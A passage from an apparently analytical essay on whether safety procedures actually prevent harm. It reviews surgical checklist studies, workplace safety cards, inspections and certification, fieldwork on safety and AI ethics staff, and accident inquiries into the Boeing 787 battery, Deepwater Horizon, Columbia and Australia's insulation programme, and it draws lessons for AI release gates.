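| 55% (as observers found in Britain) | 16% | 36% |
| 39% (as in the Dutch hospital) | 23% | 51% |

The 9% is Ontario's central estimate and the 20% is the favourable end of its confidence interval. The calculation assumes that a partly completed checklist does nothing, that the skipped operations are no riskier than the others, and that nothing else affected mortality. Even with these assumptions, the results vary widely. Ontario needs a better checklist if the top row is correct, because the current one then does little even when teams follow it. In the bottom right-hand corner, the checklist works about as well as it appeared to in 2009, so the province needs its surgical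 teams to use it.

If a study finds no effect and did not measure fidelity, researchers cannot tell whether people followed the procedure and it failed (means-ends decoupling) or did not follow it (policy-practice decoupling). A positive result is easier to interpret without measured fidelity. If researchers can show that a programme reduced deaths, people must have carried out at least some of it, and at least some of what they did must have worked.

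At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death were 77% lower than before the checklist among patients whose teams completed it, and 57% higher among those whose teams skipped it. But compliance was poor in emergencies and with the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues thought this kind of selection probably explained much of the difference between these two groups.

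Whether a case counts as means-ends decoupling depends partly on which rule is being considered. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report their checklist use, so a hospital could meet this requirement even if its teams skipped items.

Despite what their observers saw, Biffl and colleagues did not conclude that poor compliance explained the Ontario results. They thought it just as likely that the Hawthorne effect or other unknown factors had inflated the results of the positive studies.

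### Scotland, and the case for training

Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 through a national patient safety programme. The programme trained staff or supported theatre leaders, gave each health board a manager, and posted charts in operating suites showing how often teams used the checklist. In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (2019), Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues analysed 6.8 million hospital admissions that included an operation between 2000 and 2014. Three of them had also worked on the eight-hospital study.

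The study used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and compares later outcomes with it. Mortality among surgical patients barely changed before 2008, then fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and more slowly after that. By 2014 it was 0.46%, compared with 0.72% if the earlier trend had continued. This is a relative reduction of 36.6%, with a confidence interval from about 18% to 55%.

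This design deals with Auckland's problem, since an improvement already under way would appear in the earlier trend. Ramsay and colleagues also looked at 5.8 million admissions without an operation and found no such improvement, which counts against a general improvement in Scottish hospitals. Neither check separates the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes in surgery during the same years. For example, the safety programme was also trying to reduce wound infections and blood clots by other means. Ramsay and colleagues said the cause was possibly "multi factorial", and they did not assess how faithfully staff followed the checklist.

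These studies suggest that the checklist works better with training and local support than when it is simply mandated. Ontario had not required formal team training before public reporting began, although 97 of its 101 hospitals had used some educational programme or special intervention. In South Carolina, mortality fell 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with training. But hospitals that volunteer for and finish a demanding programme may be better managed in other ways. Ontario and Scotland also differ in more than training. The Ontario study's follow-up ended about six months after each hospital adopted the checklist, while the Scottish study followed the whole country for four years after the introduction period.

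Single-hospital studies have similar gaps. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* (Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2016) compared 29,250 pairs of similar patients at a Chilean hospital and found 27% lower odds of death after the hospital introduced the checklist. It did not measure compliance. Surgical infections did not fall, which is odd if the benefit came from timely antibiotics, the clearest mechanism in the 2009 study.

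*Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* (Mejia, Mendonça and colleagues, 2022) reports that checklist use in a Brazilian cardiac unit rose from zero in 2014 to 100% in 2019, while 30-day mortality fell from 6.8% to 3.1%. But mortality had already fallen from 8.2% to 6.8% before the unit had a checklist, and it rose to 7.5% in the checklist's first year. That year the unit also began publishing its results every month and investigating the causes of deaths.

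Counting positive studies does not settle whether the procedure reduced harm. Qaiser and colleagues report that mortality fell in 12 of the 13 studies in their review. But the 13 include the Ontario study, where the fall was not significant, and a Swiss study in which mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.8%, so the 12 must include at least one of these two. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, an earlier review of 25 studies, reached a less favorable conclusion, as its title indicates.

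A randomized trial would be better evidence, and in 2014 Urbach and colleagues complained that none had shown the checklist to work. Haugen and colleagues published such a trial from two Norwegian hospitals the following year. Surgical specialties started using the checklist in random order, so some were using it while others were not. Complications occurred in 11.5% of operations with the checklist and 19.9% without it, but the overall difference in deaths was not statistically significant. Random order protects the comparison from background trends and from keen departments going first, but it cannot remove the Hawthorne effect, because teams know when they are using the checklist.

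The checklist probably reduces complications when teams use it seriously, though the size of the reduction is still uncertain. The Ontario results are therefore weak evidence that the checklist is useless, and better evidence that a hospital system can report almost perfect compliance and gain very little.

### Take 5 cards

*Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) starts from what a procedure is supposed to do, whereas the surgical studies work backwards from deaths and complications. It examines the "Take 5", a short risk assessment that workers in construction and other hazardous industries complete before starting a task. The worker stops, thinks about what could go wrong, and writes the hazards and precautions on a card.

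At a large infrastructure construction project, the researchers interviewed and observed workers through alternating periods in which the cards were compulsory, optional and banned. The ban was especially useful because, if the cards make people plan better, planning should get worse without them.

Havinga and colleagues looked for evidence that the cards might prevent accidents by improving the planning of work, making workers more attentive, teaching them about hazards, or alerting the organization to hazards it needed to manage. They found no evidence for any of these. Some workers thought the cards were useful, but typically for other people or on other occasions, which the researchers called the "Not for Me" effect. The researchers think companies keep the cards largely because they leave an auditable record of diligence, which eases anxiety now and may deflect blame later.

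The study's argument is that a procedure cannot prevent injuries by improving planning if it does not improve planning. The study did not show that injury rates were the same with and without the cards, because one project has too few serious accidents for that comparison. The argument does not need a large number of accidents, but it depends on the researchers having thought of all the important ways the cards could affect safety and being able to notice a small effect through interviews and observation. The study also covers only one project, where the work may already have been well planned. Within those limits, the Take 5 is a clearer example of means-ends decoupling than Ontario's checklist, because the researchers were there to see whether workers used the cards.

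### Inspections and certificates

Some safety procedures do reduce injuries, so it would be wrong to conclude from the cards that they are generally for show. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplace inspections in California, where the safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

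Companies were chosen for inspection at random, so it is hard to attribute the result to safer companies attracting inspectors or to a trend that affected every workplace. The result is also some evidence that the rules themselves work, because inspectors enforce existing safety rules, and more enforcement should not have reduced injuries if following those rules had no effect. But an inspection might also work by frightening managers into paying attention to safety generally, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. It also doesn't show which rules were effective, since a company with a dozen useless rules and a few very good ones could still show a 9.4% improvement.

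Research on certification offers a closer comparison to the frameworks that AI developers write, because a certificate covers a management system rather than any particular safeguard. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. To be certified, a company had to identify its hazards, set objectives, train staff and review its own performance. An outside auditor checked that these processes existed, but a company could in principle have them all without preventing any injuries.

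In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined injury records of American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification to a safety management standard already had fewer injuries than others, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's benefit. To account for this, they compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, and found that injury and illness cases fell by roughly a fifth after certification. This method may miss differences the data don't record, such as a new manager who cares about safety and also wants the certificate. The evidence is therefore weaker than California's, but it counts against the idea that management systems produce only paperwork.

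### Why catastrophic risk has no such study

All these outcome studies depend on harm being common. Ontario's hospitals had nearly 1,500 deaths across the two periods, and the confidence interval still ran from a useful benefit to slight harm. The surgical checklist is also meant to prevent operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and the checks for this were the ones Colorado's teams almost never skipped. Their effect is among the hardest to evaluate because these errors are so rare. Ramsay and colleagues studied 6.8 million surgical admissions but had no data on wrong-site surgery, and they thought it too rare for significant trends to be easy to find.

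For an AI catastrophe, such as a model helping someone to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon, there may be no events to count at all. A record without events still contains some information. Suppose that each of *n* releases carries the same independent probability *p* of a catastrophe. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

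(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), where e is the base of natural logarithms. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the solution is approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, the upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe after 50 releases without one is 3/50, or about 6% per release. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 releases without a catastrophe, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

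The record alone cannot rule out a risk as high as 6%, though the actual risk may be far lower. Anyone who believes the risk is one in a million needs other grounds. The bound also rests on generous assumptions. It treats AI releases as repeated trials of the same thing, but newer models can do more. If the risk varies between releases, the bound applies roughly to the average of past releases and is weak evidence about the next one. Some harm may also take years to appear, in which case it is too early to count a recent release as harmless.

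Showing that an evaluation gate prevented harm would also require comparing releases with and without one. Suppose 1% of releases led to a catastrophe without a gate and 0.5% with one. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level would need about 4,700 releases in each group and would involve about 70 catastrophes in total.

Researchers can still run controlled experiments on single steps, for instance by testing whether AI assistance helps novices in a laboratory. As with the Take 5 cards, failure at an essential step is enough to show that the procedure does not work, but success at one step does not show whether the others work.

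## Fieldwork: what safety and ethics staff do all day

Outcome studies need many cases of harm to count. A researcher who spends months with an organization's safety staff can ask what each of their tasks is supposed to change, which requires no accident figures.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) studied the work of 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals through monthly interviews over six months and more than 240 hours of field observation by an embedded researcher. It sorted their tasks into four kinds of safety work. Demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the organization is safe. Social safety work shows the organization's own members that they care about safety. Administrative safety work keeps the management system running, and physical safety work changes the conditions in which people do the job.

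The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work. Provan and colleagues report no work aimed at reducing the risks to workers. The professionals often could not state an objective for a task, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. The professionals also found it hard to get physical changes made in the organization. One likely reason is that a safety manager can write a new form on her own authority but needs someone else's budget to replace a machine. *Benefactor or burden* (2018), an earlier interview study by the same team, found a related tension between influence through relationships and formal authority at an energy company.

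Engineers and line managers may still have reduced the physical risks, and a task can have an effect that the person doing it cannot describe. The researchers also chose their four categories in advance, from a model that two of them had proposed, so the study illustrates the model better than it tests it.

### Evidence of work in place of evidence of safety

The model comes from Rae and Provan's *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). Safety work is activity whose primary purpose is managing safety, while the safety of work is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior", though it may also prevent injuries.

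They argue that evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence of safety because it is extremely difficult to show that an organization has prevented injuries, but easy to show that it has held meetings and completed risk assessments. In the earlier formula, outsiders can check compliance (*c*) but can hardly see its effect (*e*), so an organization that wants to look safe has good reason to work on *c*.

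*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to workplace inspectors, describes how indirectly safety procedures can affect the safety of work. Rae said that safety depends directly on the environment and its equipment, the people nearby, how workers do the task, and their tools. A safety induction for new workers affects these only indirectly. It has to change what the workers know or think about, which has to change how they act on site, which has to make the work safer. People who disagree about the value of a written method statement may disagree about only one step, such as whether anybody reads it. Provan had once come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

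Inspectors depend on such documents because they cannot watch most of the work. Rae gave the example of roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even their own company has to phone the supervisor to find out where they are, and the crew works differently once the supervisor arrives.

Enforcement can make the work even harder to see. Field staff at one company told Provan that they reported only what they could not hide, which meant broken equipment that the engineers would notice anyway. This suggests that strictness can lower *e* in another way, besides through the rigid rules that worried Wijen. If managers treat every departure from a procedure as misconduct, workers will hide the departures, and managers will lose information that would show them the procedure does not fit the work.

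Rae told the inspectors that there was "very, very little specific evidence" linking safety work to the safety of work. He also said that a link of course exists and that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, which the outcome studies support. Random inspections in California reduced injuries, and weaker evidence suggests that certified management systems did too, although both consist largely of safety work. The model is more convincing as an account of why organizations can't tell their useful procedures from their useless ones than as a claim that most are useless.

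### Why organizations keep it

Rae and Provan think an organization may need safety work even when it prevents no injuries. The work helps people make sense of safety in an uncertain world. Without it, an organization could not convince stakeholders that it was doing enough, so it could not pursue its core business. If the second pump maker admitted that its bench test was useless and dropped it, hospitals might stop buying its pumps, and patients might be no better off with the replacements.

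This explains why the company needs the test, but it gives the hospitals less reason to be content with it. They have accepted a risk that they misjudge, and might have demanded a better test had they understood it. The argument is strongest when better evidence is unavailable or too expensive, so it is weak for the pump maker, which could have reassured the hospitals by testing on a low battery.

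In the talk, Provan went further and described safety as "a point of consensus amongst stakeholders". That reasonably describes how people decide how much risk to accept. But consensus can't replace injury prevention as the goal, because any test that satisfied everybody would then count as a success, even if patients were injured.

An ineffective policy can also last because of its side benefits. Dick (2015), in *From Rational Myth to Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, attributes the persistence of means-ends decoupling in the British police to the "latent functions" of carrying out a policy. In sociology, a latent function is a useful effect outside the official purpose, such as the reassurance that hospitals get from a test log. Anyone who wants to abolish such a policy has to prove that it misses its goal and also deal with the people who rely on those effects.

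Stål and Corvellec (2022), as summarized in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, found that structural separation within an organization makes managers less aware of means-ends decoupling, and that separation in time makes it seem legitimate. Presumably, managers who expect a programme to take five years to produce results are not troubled that it has produced none yet.

### Deliberate gaps and unplanned ones

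Fieldwork by Crilly and colleagues suggests when managers decouple on purpose, although it concerns policies that firms failed to carry out. They grouped the 17 multinationals they studied into pairs and trios of firms similar in industry and size. Each group contained a firm that implemented its social responsibility policy consistently and at least one that did so less consistently. They conducted 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders, including campaign groups, regulators and unions.

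Where outsiders could not easily see into a firm, its response was deliberate and depended on how executives perceived the firm's interests. The study's two food companies, called Edible and Consumption and both from northern Europe, are examples. Edible's executives mainly saw social responsibility as a source of business opportunities, and the company built it into purchasing and product development. Consumption's executives mainly saw it as a way to reduce risk and costs, and the company had no environmental, health or safety targets.

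When outsiders disagreed about what a firm should do, gaps between its policy and practice tended to be unplanned, and implementation depended on whether the firm's managers agreed with each other. At Smart, a high-tech company, managers agreed, and implementation was high. At Silicon, in the same industry, executives tended to see opportunities in the policy but had no shared idea of what it required, and implementation was low.

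Crilly and colleagues also compared outsiders' ratings with those of an agency that had more objective data. Outsiders were consistently too generous to banks and food companies. When explaining their ratings, they mentioned frameworks such as the United Nations Global Compact, whose signatories monitor their own compliance.

Applying the same pattern to means-ends decoupling would be a guess. A manager whose engineers run a useless test every day may sincerely believe in it, whereas hiding a skipped test requires knowing that it was skipped.

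### Ethics staff in technology companies

Researchers have also applied the idea of decoupling to AI ethics staff, who try to get product teams to deal with problems such as biased algorithms. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, call the field "a good candidate for means-ends decoupling". This is a prediction from theory, based on conditions that Bromley and Powell had listed, including outcomes that are hard to measure and insiders who champion an outside cause. The paper's 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, support it only in part.

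The interviewees described colleagues who were friendly to their aims but had products to launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model, shortly before its release. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw any. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams.

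Much of this is closer to policy-practice decoupling, or to having no binding policy at all. A director called Siva had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticized racial bias in the company's algorithms. The company was breaking its promise if it had promised fair products, but not if it had promised only to employ a fairness team.

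The requests for numbers look more like means-ends decoupling. When ethics staff introduced engineers to software for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. An engineer given an arbitrary target could meet it without anybody knowing whether the product had become fairer. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. An audit without consequences is a good example of a procedure followed to no effect, but the survey figure would include auditors who had only one recommendation ignored.

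Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, asked 26 AI ethics professionals at eight technology companies how well they had established their practices, and then whether those practices changed any products. The professionals had often succeeded in establishing standard release procedures, documentation requirements and reusable tools. But Ahlawat and colleagues found "significant decoupling" between these practices and changes in product direction. Ethics staff had no authority over products and found it difficult to communicate speculative harms. They got further when they could argue that regulation required a change, or that the change would improve the product's quality. Concerns that fitted neither argument tended to go unaddressed.

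One of their cases shows how a reasonable measure could miss its purpose. An ethics team at a social media company wanted to reduce differences in how the platform served demographic groups, but it had no demographic data, so it decided to reduce differences between individual users, which seemed likely to help. Suppose two users in one group score 50 and 90 on service quality, and two users in another score 30 and 70. If the company brings the first pair to 70 each and the second to 50 each, the differences between individuals shrink considerably, but the groups' averages are still 20 points apart. Without demographic data, the team might never discover this.

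Ahlawat and colleagues treat a change to the product as the outcome. For a safety procedure, such a change is only an intermediate step, since the changed product may be just as harmful as the old one.

The interviews for both studies ran from February to July 2023, so the findings are now partly out of date. The studies describe ethics teams that mostly had to persuade people, whereas an evaluation gate is supposed to be able to stop a release. If developers respect the gates, the interviewees' main complaint no longer applies, though deadlines and arbitrary thresholds could still cause trouble.

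Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025; final version June 2026) studied the managers whom ethics staff had to persuade. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, they interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about generative AI. Although ethics staff and engineers had seen product managers as the gatekeepers, the product managers saw themselves as upholding standards that their superiors set. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethical questions. When asked about obstacles, 77% of survey respondents chose a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like.

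About 80% of respondents reported at least one responsible practice. The most common was protecting data privacy, at 47%, and the least common was adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, at 14%. Adversarial testing was much more common where the company had a policy on generative AI. Smith and colleagues describe some practices as up to "fourteen times more likely" under favourable conditions, but the figure of about 14 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, odds 14 times as high would mean that about 42% of people with a policy did, making them about 8.5 times as likely to do it.

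The survey cannot show that the policies caused the testing, because a company that cares about the subject may well have policies and also test. It also measures only *c*, since nobody asked whether the testing found anything or prevented any harm. Most respondents worked outside the technology industry, in fields such as manufacturing and retail, and using a chatbot at work was enough to qualify. So the results are recent, but they are weak evidence about the companies that build the most capable models.

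### Companies that reached their goals

Field researchers have also found organizations whose procedures seem to work. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* compares four multinationals under similar outside pressure to behave responsibly. The researchers conducted 81 interviews with managers, collected 70 documents, and identified 13 initiatives that the companies had actually carried out. They counted an initiative as decoupled if both managers and the intended beneficiaries thought it had missed its goal. In three cases only the managers thought the initiative had succeeded, and the researchers gave more weight to the beneficiaries' view.

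By this measure, a mining company and a water utility mostly reached their goals, while another mining company and a tobacco company more often failed. The first two let local managers find out what was happening around a particular site and adapt the programme to it. The other two gathered information centrally and used it to standardize practices. No interviewee at the second mining company, and only one at the tobacco company, emphasized the role of lower-level managers, compared with 13 of 44 at the successful companies.

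This fits Wijen's view that uniform rules make their goals harder to reach. Other fieldwork partly supports this view. Dick and Coule (2020) found that charities were more likely to achieve their ends when they could justify departing from accepted but dysfunctional methods. *Safety a collective and embedded competency* (2023), an ethnographic study of workplace safety, also favours procedures that fit local demands, but concludes that writing them jointly with workers helps only if leaders are responsive.

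Outsiders find locally adapted practices harder to evaluate. The successful mining company's head of central finance admitted that its many local initiatives might not add up to a "coherent, well-communicated, consistent policy". An auditor would probably have preferred the paperwork of the less successful companies. If Rae and Provan are right that organizations need evidence of safety work to keep their stakeholders' consent, a company could risk losing that consent by adopting practices that work but are hard to evaluate from outside.

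The comparison is still fairly weak evidence that adaptation caused the better results. It relies on opinions about 13 initiatives, not measurements of harm, and some of the beneficiaries' opinions came from campaign groups or from the companies' managers. Tobacco companies may get less credit than water utilities for equally good programmes. Cause and effect could also run the other way. Twelve of 45 interviewees at the successful companies volunteered that social responsibility increases profits, and none did at the others. The researchers think this confidence encouraged experiments, but managers may have become confident because their programmes were already working.

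### Getting in

Fieldwork depends on permission. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Smith and colleagues recruited partly through a large technology company that circulated the invitation to its employees and partners, with an assurance that it would not see the data. Crilly and colleagues gained access to each firm through the executives in charge of social responsibility, and managers helped list the outsiders to interview.

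The resulting bias could make companies look better or worse than they are. A company that grants researchers access probably has less to hide than one that refuses, while a former employee who agrees to talk may have more to complain about than the colleagues who stayed. Each study has only a few dozen interviewees, so a handful of refusals can affect the findings.

Better access would not fix the shortage of data on outcomes. A researcher can watch an engineer test a pump for 24 hours and still not learn whether the test would catch a fault that causes an overdose. To find out, she would have to put a known fault into a pump and see whether the test detects it.

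## Accident inquiries: checks that were done and revealed nothing

After an accident, investigators know a fault was present, so they can examine each earlier check to find out why nobody learned of the fault from it. This is in effect an unplanned version of the experiment with the faulty pump.

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) draws on accident reports and distinguishes assessment, finding out whether something is safe, from assurance, demonstrating to others that it is. Regulators typically assume that one activity can do both, so that a test that demonstrates safety would also have revealed a danger if there had been one. Rae and Alexander call the failure of this assumption probative blindness. An activity is probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems.

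Their definition requires that someone carry out a specific safety activity at a particular time, that people intend or believe it to provide new information about safety, and that decision makers' beliefs do not change as a result. The term applies to a single activity rather than a technique, so a method that is blind in one factory may work well in another.

A good test of a sound machine, which confirms what everybody already believed, would also have these elements. In their case studies, Rae and Alexander add a fourth requirement, that the accident documents link the activity to a cause of the accident. They then check each activity against four other explanations, each of which lacks one of the requirements. The examples in the table are invented.

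| Other explanation | What is missing | Example with an infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Not performed | An actual activity | Engineers skipped the bench test |
| Revealing but not acted on | Unchanged beliefs | The test exposed the fault, and managers shipped the update anyway |
| Not meant to reveal anything | An expectation of new information | The company put up posters about overdoses |
| Irrelevant | A link to the accident | Engineers tested the alarm's volume, but a software fault caused the overdose |

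A blind activity can involve either kind of decoupling, depending on whether staff carried it out as prescribed, and the accident cases include both.

### The Boeing 787: a hazard the tests missed

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on another 787 in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Nobody died. In *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells. The short circuit led to thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure, which spread to the other seven cells.

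Boeing's assessment of the battery assumed that such a short circuit would make one cell vent smoke and cause no further damage. The assumption rested largely on a test in November 2006 by the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa. Engineers drove a steel nail through one cell of a charged battery. The cell heated up and vented smoke, while its neighbours got warmer but did not vent. The companies said they had done other nail tests, but the NTSB could find no records of them.

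A single test in which the runaway does not spread is weak evidence. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a runaway that spreads 95% of the time. The test conditions were also too mild, since GS Yuasa used a prototype at normal flight temperature, well below the battery's permitted maximum of 158°F (70°C), and did not ground the battery as Boeing would on the aircraft.

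After the fires, investigators repeated the experiment. The NTSB and its testing partner heated an ungrounded battery to the maximum temperature, and the runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators tested three batteries. The runaway spread in the two they had grounded, one of them at only 86°F (30°C), but not in the ungrounded one. GS Yuasa's result may therefore have been accurate for the battery it tested, but its test, like the pump maker's test on mains power, left out conditions that mattered.

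Boeing also predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB and the Japan Transport Safety Board both report this figure, though Rae and Alexander give it as once in 10 billion. Two batteries vented within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

GS Yuasa based its failure rate on about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. The calculation could have been sound, since that many cells in continuous use would need about two years without a failure to support a rate of one in 10 million hours for an eight-cell battery. But the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing how the industrial and aircraft cells were used, and noted that only the aircraft cells were exposed to changes in altitude.

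GS Yuasa used CT scans to look for bad welds and stray metal debris in finished cells, and rejected fewer than 1%. The scans were too coarse to show the individual layers of a cell's windings and might have missed small debris. GS Yuasa said it had not known this. The NTSB's own scans showed wrinkled windings, a defect that can lead to short circuits and that GS Yuasa had no process for finding. The scan arguably fits "not meant to reveal anything" as a check for wrinkles, although Rae and Alexander count it as blind. The fire destroyed the evidence of what caused the short circuit, so a manufacturing defect is only a possible cause.

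Several organizations reviewed this work. Thales, the contractor between Boeing and GS Yuasa, audited the manufacturer twice and found 11 discrepancies, none directly related to making cells. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set special conditions requiring a battery design that precluded thermal runaway, yet it approved the test plan even though none of the formal qualification tests drove a cell into runaway. Rae and Alexander describe an inverted pyramid, in which each organization used, and so endorsed, the analysis of the one below. The additional reviews made people more confident, but they did not add to the single documented nail test.

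### Deepwater Horizon: alarms explained away

The checks on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon did reveal warning signs. On 20 April 2010, its crew was preparing to cap a BP exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico when gas and drilling fluid burst out. The resulting explosion killed 11 people and sank the rig.

The crew had to find out whether a cement barrier was keeping oil and gas out of the well. In a negative pressure test, a crew reduces the pressure in the drill pipe to zero and watches it. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero. On the first attempt, the crew could not get the pressure down to zero, and it rose again. On the second and third attempts they reached zero, but each time the pressure rose.

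The crew put the high pressure in the drill pipe down to a "bladder effect", in which pressure in the surrounding pipe supposedly squeezed the drill pipe. They then took the reading from the kill line, a smaller pipe. The pressure there stayed low, and they accepted this as a pass even though the drill pipe remained at high pressure throughout.

Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating a test until it gives a favourable result. They found the same pattern in laboratory tests of the cement. The first three of four tests showed that the mixture was unstable, and people blamed the tests. The crew had already used the cement in the well when the fourth test finished.

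Doubting an alarm can be reasonable. Suppose a crew is 99% sure that the cement is sound, and that the test raises the alarm for 90% of bad barriers and 5% of good ones. After one alarm, the chance that the cement is bad is still only about 15%. It rises to 77% after a second alarm and 98% after a third, provided that false alarms occur independently. The crew attributed all the bad readings to a single harmless cause, the bladder effect, so together the readings counted for little more than one. But the effect was previously unknown, and the crew had thought of it to explain the readings.

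The rig also had a blowout preventer, a device for sealing the well in an emergency. The risk assessment for its control system alone ran to 472 pages. The preventer failed because the drill pipe had buckled and was hard to cut, a possibility the assessment did not consider. This is closer to the 787 case, because there was no alarm for anyone to explain away.

### Columbia: calculations adjusted until they passed

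The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck and damaged its wing. NASA's design requirements prohibited such debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight.

The foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, near a point where the external tank joins the shuttle. When a large piece came off the same ramp in 1983, NASA recorded an anomaly, which meant somebody had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, with no mention in the paperwork of correcting the cause. After another foam loss in 1992, one office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight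 risk".

The ramp shed foam again in October 2002, two flights before the accident. At the review for the next launch, NASA staff put the probability that the ramp would shed no foam at 99%. The Board later found that the ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, including the fatal one, which suggests a risk of about 10% per flight.

Rae and Alexander identify three faults in the 99% figure. The calculation left out several known losses, averaged the left ramp with the right one, and treated missing records as proof that no foam had come off. An illustrative reconstruction shows roughly how much these choices matter, though NASA's actual steps may have differed.

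| Way of counting | Estimated risk of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| 7 losses in 72 flights with usable pictures | 9.7% |
| Count all 113 flights, treating those without pictures as no loss | 6.2% |
| Average with the right ramp, which had no confirmed losses | 3.1% |
| Count only the 4 losses that NASA had noticed by then | 1.8% |
| Leave out 2 of those 4 | 0.9% |

The Board called the calculation a "sleight-of-hand effort", which suggests bad faith. Most of the steps in the reconstruction could also have been careless mistakes, but it would be an odd coincidence if they all lowered the calculated risk.

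During Columbia's last flight, engineers on a Debris Assessment Team used a software tool called Crater to estimate the damage from a debris strike, and it predicted dangerous damage. The team believed Crater exaggerated damage, and they judged the true damage acceptable. They had reason to distrust the tool, because nobody had validated it for a strike of this kind. But if a good result would have reassured them and they could discount a bad one, Crater could hardly have changed their decision.

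The team was also less certain than its managers realized. It asked for pictures of the wing from outside sources but did not get them. Most of the uncertainty had been lost by the time the analysis reached the mission managers. Before any analysis began, shuttle managers had said they believed the strike posed no safety issue, and they expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Rae and Alexander conclude that the work informed the team and was blind only for the decision-makers.

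### Home insulation: a danger that dropped off the list

In February 2009, the Australian government announced subsidies for home insulation as part of an economic stimulus package. Between October 2009 and February 2010, four young installers died. Two were electrocuted because of metal staples used with reflective foil insulation.

At a meeting on 18 February 2009, before the programme started, industry representatives told officials about deaths involving foil in New Zealand, but the officials did not follow this up. The programme office held risk workshops in March and completed its risk register on 9 April. Over these weeks, successive versions of the project plan showed less and less concern about training, competence and workplace safety, and the final register included none of them. Rae and Alexander call this "retrograde probative amnesia". It doesn't quite fit their own third element,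 because beliefs did change, but in the wrong direction. Their broader wording about disproportionate confidence does cover it.

One reason for the omission was that the officials and their external risk consultants each relied on the other's expertise. The consultants later said they had only run a process in which officials identified the risks, while the officials said they had hired the consultants as experts. The minister, meanwhile, heard that there had been a "comprehensive risk assessment". Officials also assumed that the states, which regulate workplace safety in Australia, would deal with any danger to installers.

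The original plan relied on a few large contractors who would train their own workers. The programme's final version let homeowners hire small businesses, which made training more important, but nobody updated the register. Until October 2009, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of installations, and they mostly checked paperwork for fraud. After the first death, officials briefed the minister on the electrocution hazard but recommended that the programme keep using foil.

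### The Nimrod safety case

Of the seven conditions that Rae and Alexander suggest lead to probative blindness, a strong prior belief in safety is the easiest to see in these accidents. GS Yuasa had its 14,000 trouble-free cells, and NASA had flown 111 successful missions. On the day of the explosion, a ceremony on the Deepwater Horizon celebrated seven years without a lost-time incident. People who expect to find no problems tend to choose methods that confirm what they believe, and to blame the method when they do find a problem.

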